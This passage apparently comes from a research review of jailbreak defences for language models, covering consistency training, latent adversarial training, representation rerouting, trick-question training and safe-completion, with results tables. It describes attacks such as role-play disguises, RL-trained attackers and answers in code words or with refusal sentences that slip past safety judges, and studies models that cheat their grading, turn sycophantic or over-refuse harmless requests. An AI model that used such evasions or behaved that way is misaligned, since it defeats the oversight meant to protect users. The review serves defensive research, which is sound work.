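The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a role-play or invented scenario of the kind PAIR produces. They tested the models on 100 other requests, first with fixed disguises of the same kind and then with an attacker trained against each model. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning on 15 of the test requests. It then had up to 40 tries at each of 83 others, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any try worked.

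| Model | Attack | No defence | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Fixed disguises | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Trained attacker | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fixed disguises | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed disguises | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The BCT figures above come from the paper's detailed results. The abstract and the running text give different figures, which also conflict with each other.

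On-policy training clearly generalized to new requests and held up against a determined search for jailbreaks, but it is much less certain that it generalized to new kinds of attack. All the fixed disguises came from the same family as the training data, and the paper deliberately left out ciphers and optimised suffixes. The trained attacker was given three examples in every round, and these were initially PAIR jailbreaks of the training requests. The attacker could have moved away from role-play as it learned, but the paper doesn't measure whether it did.

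The training pairs also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused every role-play would match the frozen copy on all 100 pairs. The paper mentions that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse too much, but it gives no refusal rates for harmless requests in the same disguises. Adding harmless pairs would be easy, because the method needs no labels. The frozen copy would answer "How do I paint a gnome?", and the model would be trained to answer the same question in a role-play.

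Scores on ordinary tasks provide some indirect evidence of the cost. Each cell gives the score before training, after BCT and after on-policy training.

| Model | Science questions (GPQA) | Maths (MATH-500) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
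| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

After BCT, gpt-oss-20b could barely do any task, so its 0% attack success rate isn't evidence that it learned to refuse harmful requests. On-policy training did far less damage to that model, but Qwen3 8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in maths, which is too large a loss to call "minimal".

The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. BCT used a learning rate ten times as high and one recorded answer per request, while the on-policy method sampled three or eight. Those settings may explain some of the damage BCT caused. Running BCT at the lower learning rate would show how much the on-policy answers contribute.

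### When the plain response is the wrong one

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. Five of these train a model on its own selected or revised answers. The other two are versions of BCT and ACT, and the table shows how these two changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

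| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the way its work is graded | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on risky financial advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Relying on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |

The increase in sycophancy (agreement with wrong answers) appears to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who had reduced it. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier work began with ordinary chat models, whose answers to plain prompts were mostly sound, while their own models were already sycophantic and the answers copied in training passed this on. This explanation doesn't fit their printed example very well, because the plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

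Their combined results for all methods suggest that ordinary chat models are at less risk. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

The restaurant-review experiment is the closest to the shortcut question. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambience and negative reviews that didn't, so a model could predict the rating from the mention alone. They then tested the model on 4,279 reviews for which that rule gives the wrong answer. The five methods that reuse the model's own answers had no systematic effect on its reliance on ambience, which fell in about half the runs and rose in the others.

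BCT reduced the reliance in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in 6 of 20. If each run were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so neither result is convincing evidence that consistency training entrenches or removes a shortcut.

Most of these methods are unlikely to help much, because a model can learn to ignore a cue only if the cue differs between the prompts it has to treat alike. Training a model on its own ratings of unchanged reviews keeps the mention of ambience and repeats any mistake it caused.

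When developers use consistency training for refusal, they need to check the plain prompt as carefully as the disguised one. Llama 3 refused a harmless question about how to "strangle options" to make money. If a developer used that question as the plain prompt, consistency training would teach the model to refuse it in every other wording. If the model answered a plainly worded harmful request, the same training would teach it to answer the disguised versions.

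Africa and Mani also found that models complied more with harmful requests after consistency training. The average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, rising in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal by itself, as Xiao and colleagues found with lists and poems.

### Training against the worst case

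Another approach is to search for changes that make the model fail and train it against them. R2D2, the model trained against optimised suffixes, still gave harmful answers to 98% of past-tense requests, which shows the limits of doing this with one kind of prompt. Latent adversarial training and representation rerouting work on activations instead, so they don't need a list of ways to disguise a request.

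Latent adversarial training lets an adversary alter the model's activations h by a small amount d. The adversary picks the d that most weakens refusal, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to refuse anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest loss for any d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ].

The loss is high when the model fails to refuse a harmful request, and ε limits how far the adversary can move the activations. In the earlier two-number example, the average harmful request had activations (4, 3) and scored 4.8 along the direction for harm. An adversary with ε = 2 can move the activations to (2.8, 1.4), which lowers the score to 2.8. If the model refuses only above 3, it now answers, so training has to change the model until it also refuses at 2.8.

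The example also shows why the method can cause over-refusal. A harmless question about strangling options might score 2.9 because it sounds violent. If the model only learns to refuse at lower scores, it will refuse that question too. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that latent adversarial training made Llama refuse more harmless questions. To avoid this, the model has to separate harmful and harmless requests more clearly, which requires harmless examples close to the harmful ones.

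Representation rerouting doesn't ask for a refusal at all. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while those on ordinary text stay the same. With h₀ for the original activations and h for the new ones, the losses are

- for harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))
- for ordinary text: ‖h − h₀‖.

If h₀ is (4, 3), moving h to (−3, 4) puts it at a right angle to h₀ and reduces the first loss to zero. The model can then no longer use its original processing to continue the harmful text, and may produce nonsense. Because the method also acts while the model writes a harmful answer, it could work even when a disguise hides the harm in the request. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often returns while the model is writing its answer.

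Both methods still learn from particular harmful texts. A disguise could shift the activations by more than ε, or lead to an answer whose activations are unlike any the model learned to reroute. A successful defence could also depend on a cue that the training texts shared, for example if all the harmful texts were blunt instructions and all the ordinary ones were friendly conversations.

Xu and colleagues list representation rerouting among the defences that fine-tune the model itself. They consider such defences durable and efficient to run, but each model needs its own training. They list 34 attacks but only 20 defences, and argue that attackers have the easier task because they need only one method that works. In their benchmark of 13 attacks and 5 defences, other measures often contradicted conclusions based on attack success alone.

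They measure a defence by the relative reduction in attack success, (α − α′)/α, where α is the success rate without the defence and α′ the rate with it. This helps when attacks differ in strength. With BCT, the trained attacker succeeded against Qwen3 8B 12.0% of the time and fixed disguises 4.1%, but BCT had removed 88% of the trained attacker's successes and 89% of the fixed disguises'. The defence was therefore about equally effective against both, and the rates differed because the trained attacker was stronger to begin with.

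Xu and colleagues measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness by comparing the model's performance on ordinary tasks with and without the defence. A model that refused every role-play could still score very well if those tasks contained no role-plays.

### Trick questions as safety training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 examples, mostly unrelated to safety, based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum for questions with a hidden catch. One such question is whether staying up late makes life longer, since it adds waking hours. The researchers expected that a model that learned to look for the catch would also notice a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request.

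The researchers trained three reasoning models with a method much like on-policy consistency training. The model answered each question itself, and a frozen copy, which was also given notes on the catch in the question, scored each token of the answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones. This second stage included no jailbreaks, so it did not train the models on the disguises used in the tests.

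The table gives the share of answers that a guard model labelled unsafe or controversial.

| Model | Test | Original | Trick questions only | Safety only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Strata-Sword | 59.4% | 50.0% | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | WildJailbreak | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | SafeDialBench | 56% | 55% | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B | Strata-Sword | 38.4% | 39.6% | 30.0% | 19.8% |
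| Qwen3 4B | WildJailbreak | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | SafeDialBench | 63% | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | Strata-Sword | 34.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | WildJailbreak | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | SafeDialBench | 65% | 59% | 59% | 50% |

Ordinary safety training helped little against the WildJailbreak prompts, and it didn't help the DeepSeek model at all. Training on trick questions alone did better on that test in all three models. Combining the two beat safety training alone in all nine comparisons, by an average of 12 points. Each figure comes from one training run, but the results agree across models and tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

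At least two-fifths of the models' WildJailbreak answers were still unsafe or controversial. Adding trick questions had a smaller benefit when combined with SInternal, a stronger method that trains models to verify the safety of answers. It lowered the average from 17.4% to 15.1% and made two of the nine results worse.

This is some of the better evidence that training without any jailbreaks can make a model robust, but it is less clear whether the catches in the questions were responsible. Wang and colleagues did not try the same procedure with 72,000 ordinary questions, so the benefit could come from the distillation or from extra practice in reasoning. They also classified 681 of the examples as safety-related and did not repeat the training without them.

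The models' written reasoning doesn't fit the researchers' hypothesis very well. Another model, without being told which version of the model had produced the reasoning, graded whether it correctly identified what a disguised request was asking for and whether a safety rule took effect before any harmful planning. Adding trick questions to safety training changed the rate of correct identification by only −1.9 to +1.1 percentage points, but raised the rate at which a safety rule took effect before harmful planning by 14 to 16 points.

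The models understood the disguised requests about as well before training as after it, but training made them more likely to act on that understanding by refusing. This agrees with evidence from activations that models often represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The result suggests that training strengthened the link between recognising harm and refusing, or weakened the tendency to follow the disguise's instructions, more than it improved the models' ability to recognise disguised harm.

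On XSTest's 250 harmless questions, the combination caused only two to five more refusals than safety training alone. Those questions are plainly worded, so they don't test whether the models became more likely to refuse elaborate prompts in general. The harmless jailbreak-like requests in WildJailbreak would have tested this.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse, and the wording of a request can mislead it. OpenAI's safe-completion training (2025) judges the answer instead, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can without breaking the safety rules. The model can therefore help with part of a request instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. If a user asks how to collect a gnome from a garden after dark, the model might suggest arranging a time with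 the owner and leave out how to open a locked gate.

Judging only the answer removes one way for a cue in the request's wording to enter the training signal. Instructions for opening the gate are equally useful to a thief whether he asked for them bluntly, in the past tense or in a role-play, so a judge given only the answer would score them the same each time. This would also avoid much of the dispute over ambiguous requests, because a history of gnome theft could be acceptable if it contained no usable method.

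The chatbot itself still reads the prompt, so it could learn a shortcut. If nearly all the risky requests in training were blunt, it could earn a high reward by being careful with blunt requests and unrestrained with everything else. The developer would still need to include risky requests disguised in varied ways.

The judge could also rely on shortcuts. When Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful answers that WildGuard had previously caught, it missed more than half of them. A chatbot rewarded by such a judge could learn to refuse politely and then explain how to take the gnome. A judge that never saw the prompt would also miss answers written in code words, as Anthropic's first answer filter did.

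Refusal rates are a poor measure of a model trained this way, because it can answer safely without refusing. A two-by-two test would have to measure how much harmful detail and how much legitimate help each answer gives, with and without the cue.

### Wider coverage or a removed shortcut

A remedy that works against an attack it never saw may have made the model less dependent on wording, or it may have covered wordings close enough to the new one. *Beyond Routine Compliance* includes a calculation that helps to separate these possibilities. It treats a disguise as a change in the surface features of a prompt and bounds how far that change can move the model's internal representation. In simplified notation, the bound is

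D ≤ ρ (A cos α + L sin α).

- D is the average movement of the representation when the disguise is added.
- ρ is the size of the change in surface features.
- α is 0° if the training data varied all the features that the disguise changes, and 90° if they varied none of them.
- A is the remaining sensitivity to features that training varied. It is small if training went well.
- L is the sensitivity to features that training never varied.

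Suppose ρ is 1, A is 0.1 and L is 1. A fully covered disguise can move the representation by at most 0.1, and a completely new one by up to 1. If training covered three quarters of the change, measured by its square, α is 30° and the limit is

0.1 × 0.87 + 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59.

A modest gap in coverage therefore removes most of the guarantee. Adding more disguises to the training data lowers α for many attacks but doesn't necessarily lower L. A model that had stopped using surface features would also have a small L. The bound can't predict the success of a particular attack, because it relies on a linear approximation and Wang and colleagues did not measure any of these quantities.

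An experiment could still test whether training weakens the shortcut of judging requests by their wording or only covers more disguises. Researchers would train copies of a model on one, three or six families of disguise, with the same total number of examples and equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in each family. They would then test every copy on families it had not seen. If robustness depends on coverage, the models should resist disguises similar to those in training but do poorly on very different ones. If training weakens the shortcut, adding families should help against both. Researchers would also check that the models still answer harmless requests in the unseen disguises, since models that refuse them may only have learned to distrust unusual prompts.

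Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models. Xu and colleagues list the alignment methods of ten well-known models, but most entries are general labels such as supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and two are "not disclosed". A low attack success rate on such a model could come from training on that same attack.

The results for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are at least as consistent with safety training that covered more wordings as with training that removed a shortcut based on wording. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, persuasive rewording succeeded more often than fixed disguises against both models, though neither attack worked often. Developers can collect fixed disguises and train on them, whereas persuasion can take a new form for each request. But persuasion may simply be the stronger attack, and its low success rates make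 it unlikely that either model relies heavily on a shortcut that persuasion can exploit.
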